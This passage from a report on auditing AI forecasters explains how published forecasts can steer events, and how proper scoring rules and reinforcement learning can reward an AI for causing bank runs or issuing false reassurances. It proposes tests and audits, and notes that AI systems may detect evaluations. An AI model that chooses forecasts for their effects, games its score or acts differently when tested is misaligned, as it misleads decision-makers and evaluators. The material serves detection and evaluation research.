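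Mirkov and Natvik tested this explanation by replacing the rules with each bank's "nowcast", its latest published estimate of the interest rate for the current quarter. If the old forecast was only a good forecast, it should add nothing to the nowcast. For New Zealand, its weight was −0.06 when they used the whole forecast and 0.11 when they used only the part that the earlier rate couldn't predict. For Norway, the figures were 0.13 and 0.02, and neither was significant at the 5 per cent level. Mirkov and Natvik conclude that their main result survives, but this is generous, because the weights are much smaller than those estimated with the rules, and the negative one is the opposite of what adherence would produce.

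The nowcast test could also miss cases where officials do adhere to the old forecast. A nowcast includes their judgement about the right rate, so if they already intend to match the old forecast, the nowcast will reflect that intention, and holding the nowcast fixed would hide the effect.

Two further checks weakly favour adherence. Mirkov and Natvik simulated 3,000 histories of a model economy, each 60 quarters long. When the simulated bank gave its forecasts almost no weight, the estimated weight was also close to zero, even if the rule wrongly left out economic output. But the model economy had only two kinds of shock, while real officials respond to many more. The second check was for another explanation, that a bank simply dislikes surprising traders, who may have expected the same rate as the forecast. Before Norway's central bank began to publish its forecasts in 2005, traders' expectations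 from a quarter earlier had no significant effect on its decisions, but that test used only 23 quarters, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

If a central bank sticks firmly to its published path for interest rates, learning the path should help traders predict later rates. Natvik, Rime and Syrstad (2019), in *Does Publication of Interest Rate Paths Provide Guidance?*, compared traders' errors shortly before and after announcements in Norway and Sweden. They measured expectations with forward rate agreements, contracts that fix an interest rate for a future period. The bank's current policy actions improved traders' forecasts, but its signals about future policy did not, whether or not it published a path.

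Another paper from Norway's central bank, *Forward guidance through interest rate projections*, found that publishing the path does move markets in the direction the bank wants. Both findings can be true, because traders may follow the path without predicting the bank's eventual rate any better. Together with the short-lived effect in Mirkov and Natvik's data, this suggests that published forecasts have little, if any, influence on the rates these banks set beyond the next quarter.

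### A test for AI forecasts

An evaluator could adapt the policy rule to anyone who controls an outcome that an AI has forecast. This is a proposal, since economists developed the test for central banks. Let A be the controlling party's action, f the AI's old forecast of that action and g a fresh forecast made from current information just before the party acts. The regression is

A = a + bg + kf + error

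If the old forecast still has a positive weight k when the fresh one is held fixed, the party may be adhering to it.

In this made-up example, an AI forecasts in January how many cars each of four carmakers will build between April and June. A copy of the AI that has not seen the January forecasts makes new ones at the end of March. The figures are in thousands of cars.

| Carmaker | January forecast | March forecast | Cars built |
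|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 93 |
| 2 | 80 | 90 | 87 |
| 3 | 100 | 110 | 107 |
| 4 | 120 | 110 | 113 |

Carmakers 1 and 2 had the same March forecast, but their January forecasts differed by 20 and their production by 6. The weight on the January forecast is therefore 6/20 = 0.3, and the same calculation for carmakers 3 and 4 gives the same weight. If every carmaker had built exactly what the March forecast said, each January forecast would have missed by 10. Instead, each missed by 7, which cuts the squared error from 100 to 49 and makes the AI look better at forecasting in January than it was.

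But the housing-boom problem applies here too. Suppose nobody at the carmakers saw the January forecasts, and the January and March forecasts have independent errors. If the January forecast's average squared error is four times the March forecast's, the best combination of the two still gives a fifth of the weight to the January forecast. An evaluator can allow for this by running the same regression for carmakers that never saw their forecasts, ideally chosen at random. If the January forecast gets a weight of 0.2 for these carmakers and 0.3 for those that saw it, only the extra 0.1 is evidence of adherence.

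The test can also underestimate the January forecast's influence. If a carmaker has already hired workers to meet that forecast, the copy's March forecast will take the new workers into account, even though the copy never saw the January forecast. The evaluator should also check whether the carmaker hired them because of the January forecast.

### Who might adhere

Four kinds of party could act to make an AI's forecast come true. Each can affect the outcome in different ways and leaves different records.

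| Party | Possible levers | Records to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| The AI, if it works as an agent with tools | Sending messages, placing orders, editing documents | Logs of every tool it used and every instruction it received |
| The operator, the company that runs it | Trading, lobbying, publicity | Trades, messages, contracts and holdings |
| A client whose plan includes the forecast | Budgets, prices, staffing, production | Earlier drafts of the plan, bonus terms, orders |
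| Traders who have bet on the forecast | Buying or selling the asset, pressing whoever decides the result | Positions, trading accounts, contact with officials |

A client may help make a forecast come true without trying to make it look accurate. If a hospital hires enough nurses for the 500 admissions that an AI predicts, it may admit borderline patients because it has the staff. If the forecast becomes a target and a manager's bonus depends on meeting it, the manager has a reason to reach that number even without knowing that it came from an AI. An AI agent with tools needs a separate investigation, because its training may have rewarded it for steering events.

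Some operators have a financial stake in their forecasts. Alexander reports that the forecasting firm FutureSearch says it is beating the stock market by 25 per cent. Its portfolio is market-neutral, meaning it is designed to be unaffected by general rises and falls in share prices. Alexander notes that the result could be luck.

The hedge fund Bridgewater has far more capital. It says on its *AIA Labs* page that its AI systems now manage billions of dollars, though it doesn't say this of AIA Forecaster specifically. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives the system a Brier score of 0.126 on questions from heavily traded prediction markets, worse than the market's 0.111. Combining the two beat either alone, so the AI had some information that the market price lacked. A firm could profit from that information without influencing events. Bridgewater's returns don't suggest unusual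 power over events either. Its AIA Labs fund gained 11 per cent in 2025, the smallest rise among the five Bridgewater funds whose results Institutional Investor reported.

None of these accounts describes a firm trying to bring about an event that its AI had forecast.

### Bettors who tried to change the result

The clearest recent cases of people acting to make a prediction come true involve bettors on the prediction market Polymarket. In March 2026 the Israeli journalist Emanuel Fabian reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem. Some bettors would lose money if Polymarket counted this as a strike. The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) describes how one of them threatened Fabian's life and offered him money to change the story. Another promised him a share of the profits. Fabian considered giving in, but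 went to the police and published his own account, *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (2026).

A month later, someone may have tampered with the weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport, whose readings settled Polymarket bets on the temperature in Paris. According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), one trader made $21,398 from a $119 bet when the sensor recorded a sudden rise on 15 April that no other station in the area recorded. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports that there were two such spikes in April and that the French weather service filed a formal complaint about tampering. At the time of these reports, the police had not established who or what had caused the spikes.

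Both schemes targeted the official record of what had happened, not the event itself. The missile had already landed, and a hairdryer held to a sensor could change its reading but not the temperature in Paris. An audit must therefore also cover whoever supplies the data used to settle a question.

Bitcoin traders, by contrast, could move the price they had bet on. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examines a Polymarket contract that pays a dollar if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. After the contract launched in February 2026, net buying or selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50 per cent in the last ten seconds of each period. The rise was largest when the result was still in doubt. Part of the price change then reversed within ten seconds, whereas a change caused by news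 should have lasted.

These late trades could overturn a result that looked almost certain. When the market gave one side at least a 90 per cent chance just before the end, that side normally lost 1 per cent of the time, but it lost 34 per cent of the time when an unusually large burst of trading went against it. Dai and colleagues considered whether the traders were only hedging, which means offsetting the risk of earlier bets, but this seems unlikely. Someone who holds a nearly decided contract has almost no risk left to offset, and a hedger would normally trade throughout the five minutes instead of in one burst at the end.

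No case here is known to involve an AI forecaster. The Bitcoin accounts are pseudonymous, so their owners may have used AI. Dai and colleagues identified the accounts by their profits and could not observe the owners' intentions. The cases are still relevant because an AI forecaster's operator could hold the same positions and influence events in the same ways.

### Compare events within and beyond reach

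If a forecaster is accurate because someone acts to make its forecasts come true, its accuracy should fall where those actions don't work. Dai and colleagues could check this in two ways. Late trading rose by only about 7 per cent for Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts, where ordinary trading has more time to decide the result. In August 2026, Polymarket also began settling its five-minute contracts on an average price, which was soon calculated over 60 seconds. A burst of trading in the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price by only a sixth as much, and the signs of manipulation largely disappeared.

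In the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts made $7.4 million during the periods that Dai and colleagues classed as manipulated. The same accounts made $8,000 over an equally long period afterwards. They were chosen for their past profits, and some had been lucky, so they would probably have done worse later anyway. But luck doesn't explain why the bursts of trading also stopped.

An evaluator can use the same comparison to audit an AI forecaster:

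1. List the parties that could gain from each forecast and the levers each of them holds.
2. Obtain their positions and their action logs, with times, including accounts held through other companies.
3. Have someone who doesn't know the outcomes sort the questions into those within a party's reach and those beyond it.
4. Score the forecaster on both groups, alongside a comparison forecaster that has no levers.
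5. Where the forecaster does unusually well, check whether anyone used a lever after the forecast and before the outcome.

The comparison forecaster is necessary because one group of questions may be easier than the other. Suppose an AI has a Brier score of 0.12 on events its operator can influence and 0.18 on the rest, while the comparison forecaster scores 0.16 and 0.19. The AI's scores differ by 0.06 and the comparison forecaster's by 0.03. Easier questions therefore account for half of the AI's gap, and the other 0.03 remains to be explained.

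That extra advantage suggests steering but doesn't prove it, because people close to an event also tend to know more about it. *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, August 2026) reported charges against a soldier accused of turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A soldier who learns of a planned raid can win such a bet without any say in whether the raid goes ahead. In October, Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026). The bettors may have had inside information or been lucky, but small bets are unlikely to have decided the appointment.

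The evaluator can separate knowledge from control by looking for events that a party knows about but can no longer change. At the start of July, a carmaker's managers know how many cars it delivered in the second quarter, but the public doesn't. If an AI with access to the company's records estimates that number far more accurately than outsiders do, its advantage must come from information. A similar advantage for the third quarter could also come from information, but managers usually know less about the future than the past, and they can still offer discounts to raise deliveries. Steering becomes more likely if the logs show discounts whenever deliveries were about to fall short of the forecast, especially if deliveries then dropped in the first weeks of the next quarter because customers had bought early.

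## Test the forecaster's incentives and behaviour directly

Comparing events within an operator's reach with events beyond it can show that somebody probably steered the outcomes, but not whether the AI itself tends to choose forecasts for their effects. To find out, an evaluator can work out what the AI's training rewarded, then watch how it answers when its forecast would change the outcome.

### Why proper scoring rules stop rewarding honesty

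A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score has this property as long as forecasts don't affect events. If an event has probability q, the expected penalty for a forecast f is

(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (f − q)² is the forecast's error. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is, from zero for a certain event to 0.25 for a 50-50 one. A forecaster without influence can't change q, so it can improve its expected score only by reducing its error, whereas one with influence can also make the event more predictable.

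Suppose an AI publishes a forecast of the probability of a bank run. If the forecast is 0.5 or less, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 0.30. Any higher forecast makes them panic, which raises the chance to 0.98. The only forecasts that would be correct once published are the fixed points, 0.30 and 0.98. The expected penalty is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 for the lower one and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.02 for the higher one. An AI that allows for its influence and minimises its expected penalty will therefore publish 0.98 and cause the run.

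Treutlein and Hudson, in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, prove that any proper scoring rule that treats yes and no alike favours the fixed point further from 0.5. Some other proper rules always favour the fixed point with the higher probability of yes, and some always favour the one with the lower probability. The paper compares the forecaster to a trader who has bought many contracts that pay a dollar if a candidate wins. The trader gains from anything that helps the candidate, and might overpay for more contracts if buying them improved the candidate's chances.

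### When the best-scoring forecast is false

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that under any strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring forecast may not be a fixed point, even when there is only one fixed point. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it is 0 or 1. With the Brier score, a small move away from a fixed point adds very little error, because the error is squared. But the move also changes the event's probability in proportion to its size, so a small move in the right direction makes the event more predictable and improves the score.

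In the earlier example, publishing a forecast of P makes a bank's chance of failure 0.2 + 0.5P. The honest forecast is 0.4, with an expected penalty of 0.24. But the expected penalty for any forecast is 0.2 + 0.1P, so the forecaster scores best by forecasting 0, even though the true chance of failure would then be 0.2. That forecast would help the bank by falsely reassuring people, but nobody could rely on it.

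Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a forecast of P makes the chance of a bank run P − 1.5(P − 0.1)(P − 0.6)(P − 0.9). Its fixed points, where the forecast equals the resulting chance, are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The Brier score gives forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 the same expected penalty, 0.09. A forecast of 1 has a lower expected penalty, 0.054, even though the chance of a run would then be 0.946.

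They also limit how false the best-scoring forecast can be. Let R(P) be the true chance after publication, and let L be the most that R can change per unit of change in the forecast. For a yes-or-no question and the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast P satisfies

|P − R(P)| ≤ L × |P − 0.5|

If L is below 1, there is a single fixed point P*, and

|P − P*| ≤ [L / (1 − L)] × |P − 0.5|

The forecast can therefore differ from the true chance by at most 0.05 if L is 0.1, and by at most 0.125 if L is 0.25. The error is smaller when the forecast has less influence and when it is near 0.5.

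For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can be designed to make the error arbitrarily small if the evaluator knows the forecast's maximum influence on the outcome. But such a rule must penalise the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, so an AI trained on it might be much less accurate near one-half than near two-thirds. The rule would also still favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated worlds with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

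### Which training methods reward influence

Whether an AI learns to exploit its influence depends on how developers train it as well as on the scoring rule. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson) compares several training methods. Suppose an AI publishes a 0.4 probability that a bank will fail, and the bank fails. Ordinary gradient training ignores any effect the forecast had on the failure and adjusts the model towards a higher forecast. Repeating this can lead to a fixed point, which is a forecast that matches the probability of failure once it is published. If there are several fixed points, the one the model reaches depends on where training started, even if another would score better.

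Policy-gradient training, a form of reinforcement learning, instead tries out different forecasts and reinforces those that score well, for whatever reason. If people see the forecasts before the events resolve, this rewards forecasts that score well by influencing the events. The same is true if a model learns what score each published forecast tends to earn and picks the forecast with the highest, or if developers search automatically for the training settings that give the best live results.

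Developers already train forecasters with reinforcement learning. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a model to research prediction-market questions by rewarding it based on their outcomes, which reduced its calibration error by 31 per cent. Such training can't directly reward the model for influencing events if the questions have already resolved or if nobody sees the forecasts. An evaluator should therefore ask the developer whether any training forecasts were public while their questions were still open, and whether anyone used live scores to choose between versions of the model.

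Researchers disagree about whether training only on past data is enough to prevent steering. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that it can be enough as part of a design they call Scientist AI. The model learns from a fixed dataset, and developers may not use the effects of its published predictions to adjust it or to choose between its saved versions. The model can still predict the effects of its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues argue that causing serious harm would require many coordinated errors, that very few possible models would make them, and that nothing in training would favour those models except by accident.

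Hudson (2025) is less confident in *Joint Scoring Rules*. A model trained on history might behave differently once it can influence events, or it might have learned to search for the answer that will score best. Competition between companies could also favour influential models. An earlier paper on Scientist AI, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), acknowledges that even a purely predictive AI could in effect choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to make.

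Bengio and colleagues have a better answer to a long campaign of deception than to a single self-fulfilling forecast, because the 0.98 forecast in the bank-run example isn't an error. For self-fulfilling forecasts, they rely on separate software that chooses between fixed points by rules people can inspect, and withholds answers that the model predicts would cause too much harm. They also acknowledge that they haven't fully ruled out a hidden goal in the network. Training on past data removes the most obvious incentive to steer events, but the evaluator still needs to test how the model behaves.

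### Early tests for hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, designed some of the first tests of whether a learning system would change its own future data to make its task easier. In one test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. A system fails if it sacrifices accuracy now to make its later task easier.

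Systems trained by ordinary gradient descent passed the test, but systems often failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement. A company that publishes forecasts from several versions of its AI and keeps copying the most successful one is doing something similar.

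Another test was a prisoner's dilemma that a system plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point but raises the next one by a full point, so a system trained to maximise only its current reward should never cooperate. Yet in three of five runs, a system trained with a simple method called Q-learning cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The system usually repeated its last action, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the benefit of having cooperated before. Q-learning attributed that benefit to the current action. A system can therefore learn to influence its future without planning.

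Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that could change its readers' interests. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also made it change those interests more. They tried to remove the incentive by moving each system to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another system would benefit from any change it made. This largely worked in the two simple tests but not for the news recommender.

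*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a later proposal from the same research, considers how to give the prisoner's dilemma test to a language model. An evaluator could describe the goal in a prompt, but the result might depend on the wording, and the model might cooperate only because it imitates people who do. The evaluator could instead retrain the model to pursue only its immediate reward, and a failure after that would be clearer evidence. But the original paper is probably in the model's training data, so the model might recognise the test. There seem to be no published results of this test on language models.

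### Three tests for a language-model forecaster

The tests below are proposals. They use invented worlds in which the evaluator decides exactly how a forecast affects the outcome, and so knows both the honest answer and the best-scoring one.

1. Describe a world with a known influence, and check whether the AI gives the honest public forecast or the best-scoring one.
2. Ask the same question twice, saying once that nobody will see the answer before the event and once that everybody will.
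3. Offer a world with two fixed points, one more predictable than the other, and see which the AI chooses.

The first two tests work best together. Suppose the AI learns that a firm has a 0.2 chance of default if its forecast stays private and 0.2 + 0.4P if it publishes a forecast of P. The correct private forecast is 0.2. These are some possible public forecasts:

| Public forecast | True chance after publication | Expected penalty | Likely explanation |
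|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.208 | The AI ignored its influence |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.222 | The AI allowed for its influence correctly |
| 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.200 | The AI chose the best score over the truth |

When the question becomes public, the AI should raise its forecast from 0.2 to 0.33, because publication raises the chance of default. A change in the forecast is therefore not enough to indicate steering. Lowering the forecast to 0 does suggest steering, because the correct adjustment is upward. An AI that merely overestimated its influence would answer more than 0.33 here.

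The evaluator should also include questions that publication cannot affect, such as how many cars a firm delivered last quarter. The AI's private and public answers to these questions should differ only by random variation. If the AI answers more cautiously whenever it expects an audience, this habit could be mistaken for steering on other questions.

The third test is necessary because an AI can steer without giving a false forecast. Both 0.30 and 0.98 are correct public forecasts in the bank-run example, so accounting for the forecast's influence doesn't determine which one to give. The evaluator could write 100 worlds like this, varying the story, the order of the options and whether the more predictable outcome is a good one. In half of them, the more predictable fixed point should be near 0 instead of 1. If the AI had no preference, it would choose the more predictable fixed point about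 50 times. It would choose it 70 or more times in only about 4 of every 100,000 such tests.

A strong preference for predictable outcomes suggests that the AI is seeking a better score, especially if the preference disappears when the AI is told that nobody will score its answers. An AI that favours outcomes that are good for people is also steering events, but towards a different goal. An AI that picks the fixed point closest to its private forecast may simply be following a sensible default. The safest answer would state both fixed points and leave the choice to the people who asked.

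An AI's forecasts may be more accurate when people see them simply because people adapt to the predictions, as they did in the box experiments in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*. Higher accuracy is therefore not evidence that the AI prefers self-fulfilling forecasts. To test for that preference, the evaluator should look at which forecast the AI chooses when it has a choice, rather than at how accurate its forecasts are.

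### Replaying history in Freeciv

A written scenario leaves out most of what makes real forecasting hard. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) built a richer test, ForecastBench-Sim, from Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on Civilization. The AI receives a report on the current state of a game and answers questions about its future. The software then continues the game and scores the answers. It can also run the same world with and without a particular change, so it can score questions about cause and effect.

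Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using the game to compare ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times.

An evaluator could extend this method to test for steering. Suppose an AI forecasts a war between two computer-controlled countries. In 200 replays the countries take the forecast into account when making decisions, and in another 200 they don't. If war breaks out in 130 of the first set and 100 of the second, the forecast has raised the chance of war from 50% to 65%. The evaluator could then tell the AI about this influence and see whether its later forecasts become more honest or merely more influential.

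Results from a game may not carry over to real forecasting. Alexander notes that the real world is harder to forecast, although the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in both. An AI might also treat manipulation as acceptable in a strategy game but not in a forecast about a real bank.

The AI may also realise that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect evaluations and change their behaviour. An AI that passes an obvious test may still steer events in real use, so a failure is more informative than a pass. The evaluator can make the tests harder to recognise by mixing them with routine work and copying the format of real requests. It also helps to compare the test results with real forecasts whose publication the evaluator has randomised.

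### Forecasts that depend on the response

Developers can also try to remove the incentive to steer. Counterfactual oracles do this by rewarding only forecasts that nobody reads. Or developers can ask the forecaster what will happen under each possible response to its forecast. This made a correct forecast possible in the earlier epidemic example, where no single probability could be correct.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that, if an evaluator knows only which things affect which, a correct conditional forecast is sure to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response, and no hidden factor affects both the response and the outcome. A bank run could easily break the second condition, since a rumour about losses might make depositors withdraw their money and lenders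 cut off credit.

Even when both conditions hold, ordinary scoring can reward dishonesty, because nobody can check the forecasts for responses that people didn't choose. Hudson gives the example of an intensive-care unit treating a type of patient who has a 90 per cent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. If the AI honestly forecasts both figures, the hospital gives the extra care, and the AI's expected Brier penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it instead claims that 95 per cent would die even with extra care, the hospital withholds that care. The false forecast is then never tested, and the AI's accurate forecast of 90 per cent without care gives it an expected penalty of only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

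Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't solve this problem in general, and propose two alternatives. One is to reward the AI mainly for how well the decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. This requires the decision-maker to put a numerical value on every outcome. The bonus must also be small enough that the AI can't earn a higher total reward by causing a worse decision, so the decision-maker has to know the smallest difference in value between any two choices.

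The other solution is to stop rewarding predictability. If n similar cases received the same forecast f and the same response, and the event happened in a share s of them, the penalty is

(s − f)² − s(1 − s) / (n − 1)

The subtraction corrects for the part of the gap between s and f due to chance. Suppose 100 towns receive a forecast of 0.7 and 60 of them have an outbreak. The penalty is 0.01 − 0.24/99, or about 0.008. A correct forecast has an average penalty of zero, however unpredictable the event. In the bank-run example, 0.30 and 0.98 would therefore score equally well, so the AI would gain nothing by causing a run. But this method requires several independent cases with the same underlying probability, which a one-off event can't provide.

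### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more AIs for conditional forecasts and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. An AI then gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable, because that helps its rivals just as much. The decision-maker relies on the most favourable forecast for each option and chooses the option that looks best.

In the intensive-care example, suppose one AI claims that 95 per cent of patients would die even with extra care, while its rival honestly says 20 per cent. The hospital relies on the more favourable forecast and gives the care. The honest AI's expected penalty is 0.16 and the dishonest one's is (0.95 − 0.2)² + 0.16 = 0.72, so the dishonest AI loses by 0.56. If both told the same lie, they would tie, but either could then win by telling the truth. Hudson proves that the decision-maker always gets the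 best option in equilibrium, when no AI can improve its score by changing only its own forecasts. Among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only this kind of competition works.

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. When training let a model benefit from its effect on decisions, the model became more accurate about the actions people chose but less accurate across all the actions, and its users stopped getting better results. Models that competed kept improving on both measures of accuracy, and their users' results kept improving too. Competition also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. The competing models can be two slightly different versions of the same model.

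The proof assumes that all the AIs know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. An AI that wanted a particular patient to die might accept a worse score to bring that about. The options must also be detailed enough. If a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, an AI could still influence which dish they order. The method suits a hospital choosing a treatment much better than a bank run, where thousands of depositors each make their own decision.

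Both approaches need AIs that are good at conditional forecasting, which has been a weakness. Alexander reports that when AI systems did badly on conditional questions about a year ago, they seemed not to fully understand the concept. Several companies now offer conditional forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute expects better evidence on the quality of these forecasts within months.

A conditional forecast may be accurate without showing what a decision would cause. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. The answer might be yes only because a bad economy helps them win. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* tries to avoid this problem by restricting its causal forecasts to decisions that one person will make soon, that are hard to reverse, and for which the AI has the full context. Few public reactions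 to a forecast meet those conditions.

This weakness also complicates the tests for steering, because an AI that can't work out how people will respond to its forecast may give the wrong public answer even if it has no tendency to steer. The evaluator should therefore first check whether the AI can correctly forecast the effects of somebody else's published forecast, when changing the outcome wouldn't improve the AI's own score.

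## Combine the tests in one audit and report the result

Even if an AI never chooses a forecast for its effects, some of its forecasts may come true because readers acted on them. An evaluator therefore needs evidence about outcomes as well as about the AI, and how much they can conclude depends on how much access they have.

| Access | Usable tests | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Control of publication | Random withholding, delayed release, small random shifts | Publishing these forecasts changed these outcomes by this much on average |
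| Logs only | Thresholds, outages, model updates, adherence to old forecasts | Forecasts changed outcomes near a threshold or around an outage |
| Public record only | Market reactions, controls for earlier news, events within and beyond reach | Forecasts changed traders' beliefs, or did suspiciously well where somebody could act |
| Access to the model | Invented worlds, replayed games, unpublished copies | The AI does or doesn't choose forecasts for their effects when tested |

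Several weak claims together don't establish a strong one. For example, an evaluator might show that an AI prefers self-fulfilling forecasts in tests and that markets react to its real forecasts, but still not know whether those forecasts changed the outcome of any real event.

### An invented audit

Everything in this audit is made up. An AI answers 2,000 questions about companies, the weather and official statistics. A computer picks 400 of its forecasts at random, and the evaluator seals them until the events are over and publishes the other 1,600. The published forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.12 and the sealed ones 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across questions. The difference is 0.04, and its standard error is

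0.20 × √(1/1600 + 1/400) = 0.011

The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from about 0.018 to 0.062, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. The 400 sealed forecasts account for four-fifths of the variance in this estimate, so sealing more forecasts would narrow the interval far more than publishing more would.

Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. The published forecasts beat that by 0.13 and the sealed ones by 0.09, so about 31 per cent of the published improvement (0.04/0.13) depends on publication. The interval for that share is wide, roughly 15 to 47 per cent. The rest doesn't depend on publication, but it may not come from the AI's own insight. If a market price available to the AI had also scored 0.16 on the sealed questions, the AI would have shown no more skill than the market.

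The evaluator then discovers that a fifth of the sealed forecasts leaked. If a leak has the same effect as publication, the sealed group's score is a mixture of the true withheld score W and the published score:

0.8W + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.16

This gives W = 0.17. The corrected difference is 0.05, with an interval of about 0.023 to 0.077, and the share that depends on publication rises to 38 per cent. If leaks had half the effect of publication, the corrected difference would be 0.044. The evaluator should report the uncorrected figure too, because it doesn't depend on a guess about the leaks' effect.

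### Break the result down by type of event

Before the draw, the evaluator had sorted the questions into three types and arranged to seal a fifth of each. These are the scores before the leak correction:

| Type of event | Questions | Published score | Sealed score | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall and statistics for past months | 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) |
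| Carmakers' deliveries | 500 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 (0.06 to 0.14) |
| Companies refinancing their debts | 500 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.10) |

Nobody can change the rainfall or last month's exports after reading a forecast, so the first row checks the audit itself. A clear difference in that row would have suggested that the draw had gone wrong, or that whoever resolved the questions had seen the forecasts.

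The overall figure of 31 per cent describes none of the three types well. On deliveries, publication accounts for two-thirds of the improvement over always answering 0.5. If we assume for simplicity that every forecast about deliveries and refinancing was 0.8 or 0.2, the delivery result that the AI favoured happened in 90 per cent of published cases and 73 per cent of sealed ones, compared with 87 and 77 per cent for refinancing. Publication seems to matter more for deliveries, but its effects on the two Brier scores differ by only 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.03, so the difference could be due to chance.

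### When two tests disagree

The evaluator ran two other tests on the delivery questions. In the half-hour after publication, prediction-market prices moved towards the forecast no more than they did when the AI published nothing. In an adherence check, carmakers' output followed the AI's old forecast with a weight of 0.30 where the forecast was public and 0.10 where it was sealed, after allowing for a fresh forecast. The price test suggests that the forecasts had no influence, but the extra weight of 0.20 suggests that managers acted to meet them.

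The evaluator should weigh each result by how likely it would be with influence and without it, rather than count each as one vote. Traders may not know that managers use the forecasts as targets, so prices might stay flat in half of the cases where influence is real and in nine-tenths of the cases where there is none. Flat prices would then multiply the odds of influence by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, which is weak evidence against it. The sealed comparison is strong evidence that influence is real.

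The adherence check doesn't independently confirm the sealed comparison, because both use the same random draw and the same carmakers. If carmakers with published forecasts happened to have a good quarter, both results would be wrong. The check does suggest how the forecasts affected deliveries, probably through managers rather than traders. Sales records could support this explanation, for example if carmakers with published forecasts offered more discounts whenever they were falling short of the forecast. If there were no such discounts, the evaluator would have to look for another explanation, but the effect on deliveries would still stand.

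The evaluator could then conclude that publication changed the outcomes for deliveries and refinancing, that the AI also predicted better than guesswork when its forecasts weren't published, and that managers probably caused the effect on deliveries. The audit gives no evidence about whether the AI wanted to change the outcomes.

### If nobody sealed any forecasts

Without sealed forecasts, the evaluator can only put bounds on the withheld score. For the 1,000 questions that nobody could influence, it is the same as the published score, 0.13. For the others, a forecast of 0.8 or 0.2 scores 0.04 if the favoured outcome happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so the withheld score could be anywhere between those figures. Averaging the two halves gives a range of 0.085 to 0.385 for the whole set. The published score for the whole set is 0.12, so publication could have made the AI look much better, slightly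 worse or no different. A longer record wouldn't narrow the range, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the forecasts had been withheld.

Assumptions can narrow the range. If experiments on similar questions suggest that publication changes an event's probability by at most 20 percentage points on average, then publication changes the expected score of a 0.8 forecast by at most 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the top of the range falls from 0.385 to 0.18. If publication also never makes the favoured outcome less likely, the bottom rises to 0.12. The second assumption would be a bad one for warnings, which people often heed. The evaluator should show how far each assumption narrows the range, so that readers who reject one can see the range without it.

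A backtest, which asks the AI about events that have already happened, gives another estimate of its accuracy without influence, because a forecast made after an event can't have affected it. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that information from after the supposed forecast date can leak into such tests. Leakage inflates this estimate, so the evaluator would underestimate how much of the AI's accuracy on live forecasts comes from influencing events.

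### Effects that cancel out

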